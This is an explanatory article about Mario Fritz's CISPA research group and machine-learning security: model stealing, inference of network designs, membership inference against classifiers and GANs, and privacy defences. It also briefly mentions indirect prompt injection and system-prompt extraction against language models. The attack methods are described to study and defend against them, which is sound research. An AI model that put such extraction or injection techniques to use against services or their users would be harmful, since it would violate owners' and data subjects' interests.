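# Mario Fritz's research group at CISPA: the security and privacy of machine learning

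## The group and its move from computer vision to security

Mario Fritz is a German computer scientist who leads a research group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. The group works on the security and privacy of machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its members look for ways an outsider can copy such a system, find out what data went into it or make it give wrong answers, and they design defences. They do much of this work with co-authors at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, also in Saarbrücken, in other CISPA groups and elsewhere.

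CISPA is a national research centre for cybersecurity and trustworthy AI. It joined the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella body of Germany's large research centres, in 2017 and became a full member in 2019, according to CISPA's own history.

Fritz worked in computer vision before moving to security. After studying computer science in Erlangen, Fritz took a doctorate at TU Darmstadt with a thesis on how computers can learn visual categories. Fritz was then a postdoc at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) and UC Berkeley from 2008 to 2010, and a senior researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics from 2011 to 2018, before joining the CISPA faculty in 2018. According to CISPA's profile, Fritz has been a professor at Saarland University since 2019. The professorship is now honorary.

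### What photographs give away

The publication record suggests that the group began moving towards security before it joined CISPA. Up to 2015, the papers on CISPA's list are almost all about computer vision and robotics: classifying materials, folding laundry with a robot, estimating where a person is looking. Two lines of work from 2014 and 2015 matter for the later research. One trained neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths training adjusts) to answer questions about images. The other recognised people in personal photo collections.

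The titles of the conference and workshop papers on that list show roughly when the group changed focus. None of the eight papers from 2015 concerns privacy or security, but two of ten do in 2016, two of eleven in 2017 and six of thirteen in 2018. Four of those six were public as preprints by December 2017, before the move to CISPA. The change was gradual. In 2019 only three of eight papers concerned privacy or security, and the group was still publishing papers on predicting street scenes. By 2023 all eight were about attacks, privacy or robustness.

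Personal photographs connect the two subjects. A program that can find one's friends in an album can also identify people who would rather stay anonymous, and *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (2016) measures how well it can do so. Fritz and co-authors assumed a recogniser that uses only the pixels of photos on social media, with no timeline, location or profile. They varied how many photos carried a name tag and how heavily the users had obscured the heads. Their system extracted features from every image with a neural network and then inferred the identities in a group of untagged photos jointly, so evidence from one photo could help identify a person whose face was blurred in another.

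*Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor* (2017) examined whether people can manage this risk themselves. Fritz and co-authors surveyed users about which kinds of private information they minded sharing, then asked them to judge images. The users often failed to follow their own stated preferences. The researchers also built a labelled image collection and trained models on it to recognise private content and to score the risk for a given user's preferences. Their model predicted privacy risk better than people did. Such a model could warn users before they post, but it can't protect a photo that is already online.

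*Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) aims to protect users from automatic recognition in the photos they post. Blurring is ugly and works less well than one would expect, so Oh and colleagues turned to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet a model gets them wrong. A user could alter a photo in this way before posting it, but whoever runs the recogniser can apply a countermeasure, and the user does not know which. The researchers used game theory to model this, with the user choosing among alterations and the recogniser's operator among countermeasures. They derived the user's best strategy, which keeps the recognition rate below a known ceiling whichever of these countermeasures the operator chooses. A countermeasure they did not include in the game could still break this guarantee.

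Here the person attacking the machine learning system has the legitimate interest, and the recogniser is the threat. Most of the group's later papers reverse these roles, but the reasoning is the same. Each side chooses its strategy in anticipation of the other's, and a method is judged by how well it works against an opponent who knows about it.

### A classifier behind an online interface

Suppose a company sells bird identification online. It has collected many photographs and labelled each with the right species. These labelled photographs are its *training data*. The company has used them to train an image classifier, which is a neural network. Training adjusted the network's internal numbers, or *parameters*, until its answers mostly matched the labels. A customer uploads a photo, pays a small fee and receives an answer.

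Along with a name, the classifier usually returns a list of *class probabilities*, one for each species it can identify, which add up to one. For example, it might give 0.91 for house sparrow, 0.06 for tree sparrow and the remaining 0.03 spread over all other species. Customers like having the probabilities because they show how sure the model is. They are also useful to an attacker, because the small numbers show which species the network treats as similar and by how much, and these numbers are rarely the same for two networks, even when both identify a house sparrow.

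The security of the service depends on who is attacking it, so researchers begin with a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A rival firm might want its own bird classifier, know nothing about the company's network and be able to pay for fifty thousand answers. A photographer might want to know whether the company trained on pictures taken from a private website, and would already have those pictures. A limit on the number of queries is a defence against the rival but may do nothing against the photographer, who needs only a few. The system under attack is called the *victim model*.

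An attack depends most on what the attacker can see. Customers have *black-box access*, meaning they choose the inputs and see the outputs but nothing in between. Someone who obtains the file with the parameters, through a leak or because the company published it, has *white-box access*. That person can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the network's answer, and the most effective adversarial examples rely on this calculation. An attacker with only black-box access has to estimate the effect from many queries, or prepare the alteration on a different network and hope that it also works on the target.

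### Reading a network's design from its answers

Companies keep models behind an interface partly to protect their internal details. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) tested how much of this information stays hidden. All four authors, including Fritz, were then at the Max Planck Institute, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference.

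They trained a classifier of classifiers, which they called a metamodel. They first trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, varying twelve attributes, including the number of layers, the type of unit, the training algorithm and the portion of the data used to train each network. After discarding the weak networks and combining some of the others into groups that produce a joint output, they had 11,282 models whose design they knew. They sent the same 100 digit images to 5,000 of these models and trained the metamodel to predict the twelve attributes from the outputs alone. They then tested it on 1,000 networks that had not been used to train it.

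Given full class probabilities, the metamodel predicted the correct value of an attribute 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% by chance. Accuracy was much higher for some attributes, reaching 94.6% for whether the network used dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The metamodel even predicted the training algorithm, which is not part of the finished network, 71.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

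How much leaks depends heavily on how much the interface returns:

| What the black box returns for each of 100 images | Average accuracy over twelve attributes |
|---|---|
| Probability of every digit | 73.4% |
| Digits ranked by likelihood, without numbers | 69.7% |
| Only the least likely digit | 54.4% |
| Only the most likely digit | 39.5% |
| (Guessing) | 34.9% |

Oh and colleagues concluded that 100 single-label answers already reveal a great deal, but for ordinary images this is true mainly when the answer is the least likely label, which a real service has little reason to return. Given only the most likely label, the metamodel barely beat guessing, because good classifiers mostly agree on which digit an image shows.

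An attacker who designs the input does better, though. The researchers optimised a single image so that networks containing a certain kind of layer would classify it as a "1" and networks without that layer would classify it as a "0". From the top answer to that image alone, an attacker could tell whether a network had the layer 94.8% of the time. With an image made for each of the twelve attributes, the average accuracy was 52.7%. Hiding the probabilities therefore reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. The crafted images look unnatural, so a provider who monitors incoming queries might notice them.

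The attacker first has to guess what range of designs the victim's model might have and train thousands of example networks, which took 40 days of computing on a graphics processor even for tiny digit readers. If the guess is wrong, the attack works less well but does not fail completely. When the researchers trained the strongest version of the metamodel on shallower networks and tested it on deeper ones, it kept about 81% of its advantage over chance.

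Training thousands of realistic photo classifiers was not feasible, so they used 19 publicly available ones from five design families. With a hundred queries, they identified a model's family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They then made adversarial examples, which caused the victim model to misclassify 82.2% of images when they knew nothing about it, 85.7% when they used the predicted family, and 100% when they had white-box access. On unaltered images, the five families had error rates between 28% and 38%. The paper's abstract suggests that it is hard to draw a line between white-box and black-box models. Based on these results, the distinction seems blurred but still real, because design details are easy to infer but help an attacker much less than the parameters would.

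Few attackers want a network's design for its own sake. In the group's later work they mostly have one of three goals, and the bird service can illustrate each:

- **Copying the model.** The rival firm buys answers and trains its own network on them, the attack that Knockoff Nets (2019) made practical for image classifiers.
- **Learning its training data.** The photographer tests whether particular pictures were in the collection. GAN-Leaks (2020) carried this question over to models that generate images.
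- **Misleading it.** A dealer in protected species alters a photo so that the service names a common bird. For language models the same goal leads to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read while working for someone else.

The last goal has become more important as models have begun to act on their users' behalf. The group's 2026 papers also address when a developer should release a powerful model at all.

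### Funding and partners

The largest project Fritz has coordinated is ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI. It is a network of research institutions and companies built on ELLIS (the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems), an association of machine learning researchers. Fritz is an ELLIS fellow. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, describes ELSA as a "virtual center of excellence" on safe and secure AI. Its research covers technical robustness, privacy-preserving methods and human oversight, with applications from health to autonomous driving. One of its stated grand challenges is to move from defences that seem to work to proven guarantees.

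ELSA began on 1 September 2022 under EU grant 101070617, with 26 founding members in eight countries. The EU contributed about 7.5 million euros, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland a further 2.5 million, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center*. The grant was due to end in August 2025, but the European Commission extended it by a year, as Engel (2025) reported in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*. By then, more than 220 papers had acknowledged ELSA's support, and twelve small companies had received 60,000 euros each. The paper count covers the whole network, not just Fritz's group. After the extension, ELSA added more institutions; ELLIS's *ELSA Expands* announces fifteen but lists fourteen.

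The extended funding period ended on 31 August 2026. The members had met in Saarbrücken in May for their last general assembly, according to ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly*. Some of the work may continue under other grants. In the April presentation *ELSA*, Angelov (2026), one of the network's research leads, listed one further EU proposal under review, another in negotiation and a German one in preparation.

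ELSA's researchers also advised the EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 Fritz joined the Office's new Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts can alert it to systemic risks from such models. Sahar Abdelnabi, who earned her doctorate in Fritz's group, is also a member (Michely, 2026, *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office*).

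Two German projects are closer to the group's daily research. PriSyn developed models that generate artificial patient data under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one patient's record can affect what is released. Its federal funding was 2.2 million euros (Theobald, *PriSyn project makes medical data securely usable*, 2023), and it ran from August 2023 to December 2025 (CISPA, *PriSyn Abschlussbericht* [final report], 2026). AIgenCY studies how generative AI affects cybersecurity, especially that of critical infrastructure. The Fraunhofer institute AISEC leads the project, and its partners include two Berlin universities and the company Aleph Alpha (CISPA, *Examining cybersecurity in the era of generative AI*). Its end date is 2027 (Freie Universität Berlin, *AIgenCY*).

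## Copying a model through its predictions

The rival firm's attack on the bird service, training a network on purchased answers, is known as *model stealing* or *model extraction*. Earlier attacks worked only on fairly simple models, and some needed part of the victim's training data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) showed that an attacker can copy large image classifiers while knowing almost nothing about them. The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2019.

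The attacker in their threat model has only black-box access, and each query returns a list of probabilities without class names. The attacker does not know which photos the company trained on, how its network is designed or what the classes mean. The attacker wants a network that does the same job about as well on new photos, though its parameters may be quite different from the victim's, and so does not need the design details that the group's earlier metamodel could infer.

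### The attack step by step

The attacker starts with a large public image collection that has no deliberate connection to the victim's task. In the main experiments this was ImageNet, with 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories. The attacker picks a number of images, B, sends them to the victim model and stores each one with the probabilities that come back. These pairs form the *transfer set*. The attacker then trains a network, the "knockoff", to give the same probabilities for the same images, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

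L = − Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ

Here yₖ is the probability the victim model gave to class k, and ŷₖ is the copy's. The loss is smallest when the copy's probabilities match the victim's. In ordinary training, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, but the attacker can use all of the victim's probabilities, including the small ones.

Unrelated images work because a bird classifier has no "not a bird" class, so it returns a list of bird probabilities even for a photo of a sofa. Those probabilities depend on the colours, textures and shapes the classifier relies on, and tens of thousands of these lists show how it turns those features into classes. It also helps that the attacker's network has already been trained on ImageNet and can recognise many visual features.

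One of the victim models recognised 256 categories, including Homer Simpson. The transfer set contained no pictures of Homer, only unrelated images to which the victim model had assigned a high Homer probability. In a short summary of the work, Orekondy and colleagues reported that the copy still recognised Homer 92% of the time.

The researchers attacked four classifiers with 60,000 queries each. These are the results for randomly chosen ImageNet photos:

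| Victim model | Task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy as share of victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% | 96% |
| CUBS200 | 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 89% |
| Indoor67 | 67 types of indoor scene | 74.9% | 66.5% | 89% |
| Diabetic5 | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 82% |

The last row makes the attack look better than it was, because guessing would score 20% on a test set with five equally common grades. The copy kept about 73% of the victim's advantage over guessing. The bird result is more impressive, since only two of the 200 species had a matching ImageNet category. But ImageNet also contains many other birds, so its photos were somewhat related to the task.

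Sending images at random probably wastes queries, as a bird classifier should reveal more when shown birds than when shown dogs. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program gives each category of the attacker's images a score. At each step it picks a category, favouring high scores, sends a few images from it and computes a reward from the answers. A reward above the recent average raises the category's score, and one below it lowers the score. The reward can combine three things:

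- how far the victim's top probability exceeds its second, which suggests that the image resembles the victim's training data;
- how much the answers vary across classes;
- how badly the copy currently predicts the victim's answer.

This helped a great deal when the attacker's collection included the victim's own training images. The bird copy then needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 60,000. In the more realistic case, with ImageNet alone, random choice was simpler and nearly as good. The bird copy improved only from 68.0% to 69.7%, and the eye disease copy got worse, falling from 47.7% to 44.6%.

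The copy does not have to share the victim's design either. Two common designs, ResNet-34 and VGG-16, copied each other about as well as they copied networks of their own design. Larger networks generally made better copies, and AlexNet, an older and simpler design, made the worst.

Returning less information gave only modest protection. For the 256-object classifier, rounding the probabilities to two decimals left the copy with 99% of its original accuracy. Returning only the top five classes left it with 96%, and the top two with 91%. When the service returned only the most likely class, the copy still kept 76% to 84%. Such labels had been almost useless for inferring a network's design from 100 ordinary images, but an attacker who collects tens of thousands of them can train a copy on them.

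### What a copy costs

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that reports facial characteristics. They sent it public photos of faces, because it returned nothing for images without a face. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy, and the researchers reported paying "as little as $30" in fees.

Orekondy and colleagues did not state how many queries the $30 bought, but they put the price of such services at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries. Their graphs go up to 30,000 queries, which would cost $30 to $60. The 60,000 queries used against each of the four test classifiers would have cost $60 to $120.

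This price covers only the answers used to train the copy. It excludes computing, the attacker's time and the answers used to test the copy. The researchers had no access to the company's test data, so they built their own test set from the service's answers on about 5,000 images, which they checked by hand. Their accuracy figures therefore partly measure agreement with the service. Still, the attacker avoids collecting and labelling the right photos, which is often the expensive part of building a classifier.

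### Which conditions the attack needs

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested how much the attack depends on favourable conditions. The team, from Aalto University, the University of Waterloo and the security company F-Secure, first repeated the experiments with 100,000 ImageNet photos. Their copies reached 97% of the victim's accuracy for objects and 91% for birds, both slightly higher than in the original experiments, but only 75% for eye disease.

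In the original experiments, both the victim and the copy had started from networks trained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues then attacked small networks trained from scratch instead. The copy's accuracy fell from 97% to 59% of the victim's for a traffic sign classifier, and from 93% to 73% for a classifier of animals and vehicles. They attributed the drop to the difference in design between victim and copy. However, when both had ImageNet training but different designs, the copies still reached 92% and 87%, so the shared starting point seems to matter more than the design.

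The attacker's images also need to be varied, though they need not match the task. When the attacker sent only retina scans to the other classifiers, the copies' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%.

Atli and colleagues also found that hiding the probabilities can help much more than the original paper suggested. When they used only the top label, the accuracy of their bird copy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% and that of their object copy from 68.5% to 41.9%, while the traffic sign copy barely changed. They attributed the difference to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more when there are 200 possibilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because their copy of a ten-class model trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, also lost 17.5 points. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, measured a loss of only 0.2 points on the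 same dataset. The protection from hiding probabilities probably depends a lot on how the attacker trains the copy, so a provider shouldn't count on it.

A provider could also look for unusual queries, such as photos of sofas sent to a bird classifier. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to distinguish the victim's training photos from ImageNet photos. For the bird classifier, it caught 93% of the attacker's images and let through 93% of the legitimate ones. For traffic signs and eye scans, both figures were 99%. For the 256-object classifier, it caught only 63% and let through 56%, because ImageNet contains much the same objects.

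These figures assume that honest customers send photos like those in the training set. Even then, the bird filter would reject about 70 of every 1,000 legitimate photos. The bigger problem is an attacker who knows what the service does and collects bird photos from the web. The filter then has nothing to detect, and the copy is also likely to be better. Atli and colleagues concluded that a strong but realistic attacker could copy complex models without detection. They recommended more work on watermarks, which help an owner recognise a stolen copy but do not prevent theft.

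### Poisoning the answers

The group's own defence, Prediction Poisoning, was presented at ICLR 2020. It alters the model's answers, exploiting the fact that attackers, unlike customers, train on them.

During training, the attacker's computer calculates a *gradient* from the answers. Its negative gives the direction in which to shift the copy's parameters so that the loss falls fastest. The defender returns an altered list of probabilities, ỹ, instead of the true list, y, and chooses it so that this direction changes as much as possible:

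maximise over ỹ: ‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

subject to: ỹₖ ≥ 0, Σₖ ỹₖ = 1 and ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ε

G is a matrix with one row per class, and each row gives the parameter change that would most quickly make the copy more confident in that class. Gᵀy is therefore the step the attacker would take after a true answer, and Gᵀỹ is the step after an altered one. Dividing each step by its length leaves only its direction, and the squared difference between the two directions equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. The final condition limits the error: the absolute changes to the probabilities may sum to no more than ε, which can be at most 2.

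The defender cannot see the attacker's network, so Orekondy and colleagues calculated G on a stand-in network. An untrained one with random parameters worked best. Because the exact optimisation is hard, they had the defender try every answer that puts all the probability on one class and keep the one that turns the gradient furthest. The defender then mixes as much of that answer into the true one as the limit allows.

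Suppose the true answer is 0.91 for house sparrow, 0.06 for tree sparrow and 0.03 for everything else, and the most damaging class is tree sparrow. With ε = 0.5, the service would return about 0.67 for house sparrow and 0.31 for tree sparrow. The customer still gets the right name but a misleading picture of the model's confidence. Tree sparrow overtakes house sparrow only when ε reaches about 0.86. If the true answer gave house sparrow a probability of 1, this would happen at ε = 1. This is why the defence can make large changes before the service's accuracy falls much.

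Orekondy and colleagues tested the defence on six classifiers against four attacks with 50,000 queries each. On handwritten digits, it cut the Knockoff copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the service's own accuracy fell by less than one point. On birds, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the service's fell by two points. Using random noise instead to push the digit copy below 70% would have reduced the service's accuracy to 56.4%.

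However, the gradient usually still points in a direction that improves the copy. In a test on CIFAR10, the average deviation was 24.9 degrees at settings that kept the service's accuracy within 10% of its original level, even though the defender could use the attacker's exact parameters. At that angle, the copy improves more slowly. The average passed 90 degrees only at the maximum ε of 2, where the answers would be useless to customers.

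The researchers also tested ways around their defence. The most effective was to ignore the probabilities and train the copy on the top label alone. This restored almost all of the copy's accuracy against a variant of the defence that never changes the top label, but against the full version, the copy on CIFAR10 was still nine points less accurate than without the defence. Sending each image several times, or sending cropped and mirrored versions, did not help the attacker more than this.

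Later defences built on the same idea. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the shortcut with a provably optimal algorithm, which changed the attacker's gradient more. Attackers also began to reconstruct the original predictions. One method, described in *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), averages the predictions for several altered versions of an image to smooth out the defender's changes. Another, tested in *QUEEN* (2024), statistically estimates the original probabilities from the altered ones. A defence that passed its designers' tests in 2019 now has to withstand attackers who know how it works.

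In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that a defence that alters every answer must stay mild to keep honest customers, so it offers little protection against attackers who use only top labels. They cited a label-only attack that reached about 93% of the victim's performance on CIFAR10. Their own defence, which competes with the group's, examines each account's recent queries together and returns random labels once the account seems suspicious. This allows much stronger poisoning, but it assumes that honest queries are, on the whole, closer to the training data than an attacker's. An attacker with a good collection of bird photos may break that assumption, as with the filter of Atli and colleagues.

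### Beyond image classifiers

The group has since extended model stealing to systems that do more than choose a label. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) copies control policies, which are programs that turn sensor readings into actions such as motor commands. The attacker has no access to the system being controlled and does not know the normal range of the readings. The researchers found that a policy is harder to imitate on realistic readings than on unrealistic ones, so the attacker can use that difficulty to choose better queries.

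In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025), Shen, Zhuang and colleagues attacked models that write reports on chest X-rays. Patient images are hard to obtain, so the attacker sends the model everyday photos with added adversarial noise. The attack copied the report-writing ability without any medical data, which suggests that restricting access to patient records does not by itself protect a model trained on them.

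The valuable part of a service built on a language model may be the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions a developer gives the model. Users can often trick a model into repeating these instructions. *ProxyPrompt*, by Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2025), replaces them with a substitute that makes the model do the same task but is of little use to anyone who extracts it. In tests on 264 combinations of model and prompt, it protected 94.7% of the prompts, compared with 42.8% for the next-best defence.

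A language model's ordinary answers can be used as training data to copy its abilities, without access to hidden text or probabilities. Developers routinely train small models on the answers of their own larger ones, a practice known as *distillation*. Some now report that competitors distill their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. If they are right, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a provider that examines accounts one at a time could easily miss the scale of the copying.

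## What a model's outputs reveal about its training data

The photographer in the bird example needs an attack called *membership inference*. The attacker has a record and some access to a trained model, and decides whether the record was in the training data. Records in the training data are called *members*. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tried it on classifiers from Google's and Amazon's commercial training services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records.

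Finding out that a person's medical record was in a model's training data can reveal private information about them. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who discovers that a neighbour's record was used learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The attacker must already have the record, or most of it, so the likely attackers are people or organisations that hold some of the person's data and want to know more.

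The attack relies on *overfitting*, a model's tendency to fit its training examples more closely than new ones. A bird classifier might give the right species a probability of 0.99 for a photo from its training data and 0.80 for a similar new photo.

Shokri and colleagues had trained several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target model, and used them to learn how its outputs differ between members of its training set and non-members. In *ML-Leaks* (2018), Salem, Zhang and colleagues, including Fritz and Michael Backes of CISPA, showed that an attacker needs much less. One shadow model worked about as well as ten, and it could even be trained on unrelated data. A shadow model trained on newsgroup texts helped find 93% of the members of an image classifier's training set, with 94% precision. The simplest attack used no shadow model and flagged a record as a member whenever the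 target model's highest output probability passed a threshold. However, that image classifier was badly overfitted, with accuracy 78 percentage points higher on its training images than on new ones. On a dataset where the gap was two points, the attack did little better than guessing.

### GAN-Leaks

An image-generating model gives no confidence score for a given photo, so the attacker needs another sign that the photo was in the training data. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) developed one for generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *GAN-Leaks*. In a GAN, a *generator* network turns a list of random numbers, the *latent code*, into an image, and a *discriminator* network learns to distinguish these images from real ones. The developer trains the two against each other and then usually discards the discriminator.

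The attack assumes that a generator can reproduce its training images more closely than other images. The attacker looks for the closest match to the record that the generator can produce, and guesses "member" if the distance between the two is small. For images, the distance combines differences between pixels with differences between visual features that a neural network extracts. How well the attacker can search depends on the access, which Chen and colleagues divided into four levels:

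- With generated samples only, the attacker collects many of them (20,000 in the experiments) and takes the nearest one.
- An attacker who can also choose the latent code adjusts it by trial and error until the output resembles the record.
- With the generator's parameters, the attacker can calculate how each change to the code alters the image, which makes the search faster and more accurate. Researchers often publish generators in this form.
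- With the whole model, the attacker also has the discriminator. Its scores are the best evidence of membership, because it learned directly from the training images.

A small distance can also mean that the image is simple. Almost any face generator can reproduce a plain, front-facing portrait, while a face half hidden by a patterned hat is hard for all of them. The researchers therefore *calibrate* the distance using a reference generator trained on other data:

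L_cal(x) = L(x, R(x | G_v)) − L(x, R(x | G_r))

Here x is the record, G_v is the victim's generator and G_r the reference generator. R(x | G) is the closest match to x that the attacker finds with generator G, and L is the distance. The lower the result, the more likely x is to be a member. These invented numbers show the effect:

| Photo | Distance with victim | Distance with reference | Calibrated distance |
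|---|---|---|---|
| Plain portrait, not a member | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Face under a patterned hat, a member | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.15 |

Without calibration, the plain portrait appears to be the training-set member. Subtracting the reference distance reverses the order, because the victim model reproduces the difficult photo much better than a generator that wasn't trained on it.

### How much the generators leaked

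The researchers tested the attack on celebrity faces, intensive-care records and the locations of Instagram users in New York. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. The size of the training set made the biggest difference, as these scores for attacks with the generator's parameters, before calibration, show:

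| Training records | Faces | Medical records | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 2,048 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 4,096 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Largest set tested | 0.55 (20,000) | 0.54 (8,192) | 0.49 (10,000) |

The face column is for PGGAN, the GAN that produced the most realistic faces in the study. Withholding its parameters gave little protection when the training set was small. With 1,024 faces, the attack also reached an AUC of 0.95 using generated samples alone. This matters for medicine, where collections are often small. The attack's success also depended on the type of generator. With 512 medical records and only generated samples, it scored 0.87 against one design and 0.54 against another.

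With large training sets, access and calibration mattered more. These are the scores for 20,000 faces, before and after calibration. VAEGAN is a hybrid also trained to reproduce its training images.

| Attacker's access | PGGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Generated samples only | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Samples and latent codes | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Generator's parameters | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.76 |

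With 4,096 training records, calibration also raised the score from 0.67 to 0.75 on medical records and from 0.50 to 0.67 on locations. The earlier attack LOGAN trains its own GAN when it has only generated samples. With that access, it did slightly better against PGGAN, scoring 0.56, and with access to the discriminator it scored 0.91.

The scores for 20,000 faces come from an easier version of the task, in which all photos of a person are either in the training set or outside it. When the researchers picked photos at random, so that the same person could appear both in the training set and outside it, the uncalibrated score against PGGAN's parameters fell from 0.59 to 0.54. The attack therefore probably detects, in part, the person rather than the particular photo, which may still be a privacy breach, though a different one from revealing that a specific photo was used in training.

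### Differential privacy and its cost

The most general defence is *differential privacy*. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less one record can change the probability of any result, and the less an attacker can learn about whether that record was in the training data. δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To achieve this, developers usually shorten, or *clip*, any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit at each training step, so that no single record has much influence, and then add random noise.

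Chen and colleagues trained PGGAN on faces with differential privacy. The attack's score fell from 0.68 to 0.59 when the attacker had the generator's parameters, and from 0.54 to 0.53 when the attacker had only generated samples. Image quality suffered slightly. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images more closely resemble real ones, rose from 14.86 to 15.63. Training took ten times as long. To keep the faces presentable, they could add so little noise that ε exceeded ten billion, which in practice guarantees no privacy. The experiment shows that a little noise hinders this attack. The method reduced the other generators' image quality too much to be worth testing.

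*GS-WGAN*, which Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, uses the noise more sparingly. Only the discriminator sees real data, and the developer never releases it. The generator learns about the data solely through the gradients that the discriminator passes back, which indicate how each pixel of a generated image should change to look more real. Clipping and noise are therefore necessary only at that point:

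ĝ = M(∇_{G(z)} L) · J

The first factor is the gradient from the discriminator after M has clipped it and added noise. The second, J, describes how the generator's parameters affect the image it produces. J can be computed without the private data, so it needs no noise, and the discriminator can train normally.

Clipping also does less damage than usual. In an ordinary GAN, the researchers measured gradient lengths that varied widely and averaged about 12, so a typical limit such as 4 removes much of the information. They instead used the Wasserstein distance as the training objective, which keeps the lengths close to 1. A limit of 1 then changes the gradients little, and the developer doesn't have to search for a good value. They also divided the data among many discriminators and used only one at each step, which lowers ε further.

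To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 60,000 generated images and tested them on real ones. All the private methods in the comparison had ε = 10:

| Training images for the classifier | Handwritten digits | Items of clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 99% | 91% |
| From GS-WGAN | 80% | 65% |
| From the best earlier private method | 68% | 62% |

The improvement over earlier methods is clear for digits and small for clothing, but both results are still much worse than with real data. The guarantee is also loose, since e^10 is about 22,000. The images were small and greyscale, much simpler than the patient data for which the group later developed private generators in the PriSyn project.

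### RelaxLoss

People who train classifiers often reject differential privacy because it reduces accuracy. *RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) gives up the formal guarantee to try to preserve accuracy. Ordinary training pushes the loss on training examples towards zero, while the loss on new examples stays higher, and attackers exploit this gap. RelaxLoss instead aims for a loss α that the model can also reach on new examples.

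While the average loss of a batch is above α, training proceeds as usual. Once it falls below α, the method alternates between moving the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the loss, and training towards softened answers, in which the correct class keeps its current probability and all other classes share the rest equally. If the model assigns a photo of a house sparrow a probability of 0.45 for house sparrow and 0.50 for tree sparrow, training towards the softened answer removes the tree sparrow's lead, so the model is more likely to be right even though it is less confident.

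The researchers tested seven classifiers on images, medical records and shopping histories. They chose α so that the classifiers' accuracy would not fall, and it rose for five of them. Before the defence was added, the most successful standard attack on each model was right 66% to 98% of the time. Afterwards, no standard attack was right more than 51% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. These results probably overstate the protection, because the attackers had set their thresholds on undefended models. Attackers who knew about the defence and prepared for it were right 54% to 58% of the time against five of the models, 68% against the sixth and 84% against the seventh. The defence still helped in every case, but a developer can't know in advance how much it will help.

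### Can an attacker be sure about anyone?

All these figures are averages over many records. Carlini, Chien and colleagues objected in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that an average is a poor guide to whether the attacker can be sure about any one person. Suppose an attack identifies one member in fifty with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. On equal numbers of members and non-members, it is right only 50.5% of the time, yet it reveals with certainty that some people's records were in the training data. Another attack could have a much higher average without being certain about anyone.

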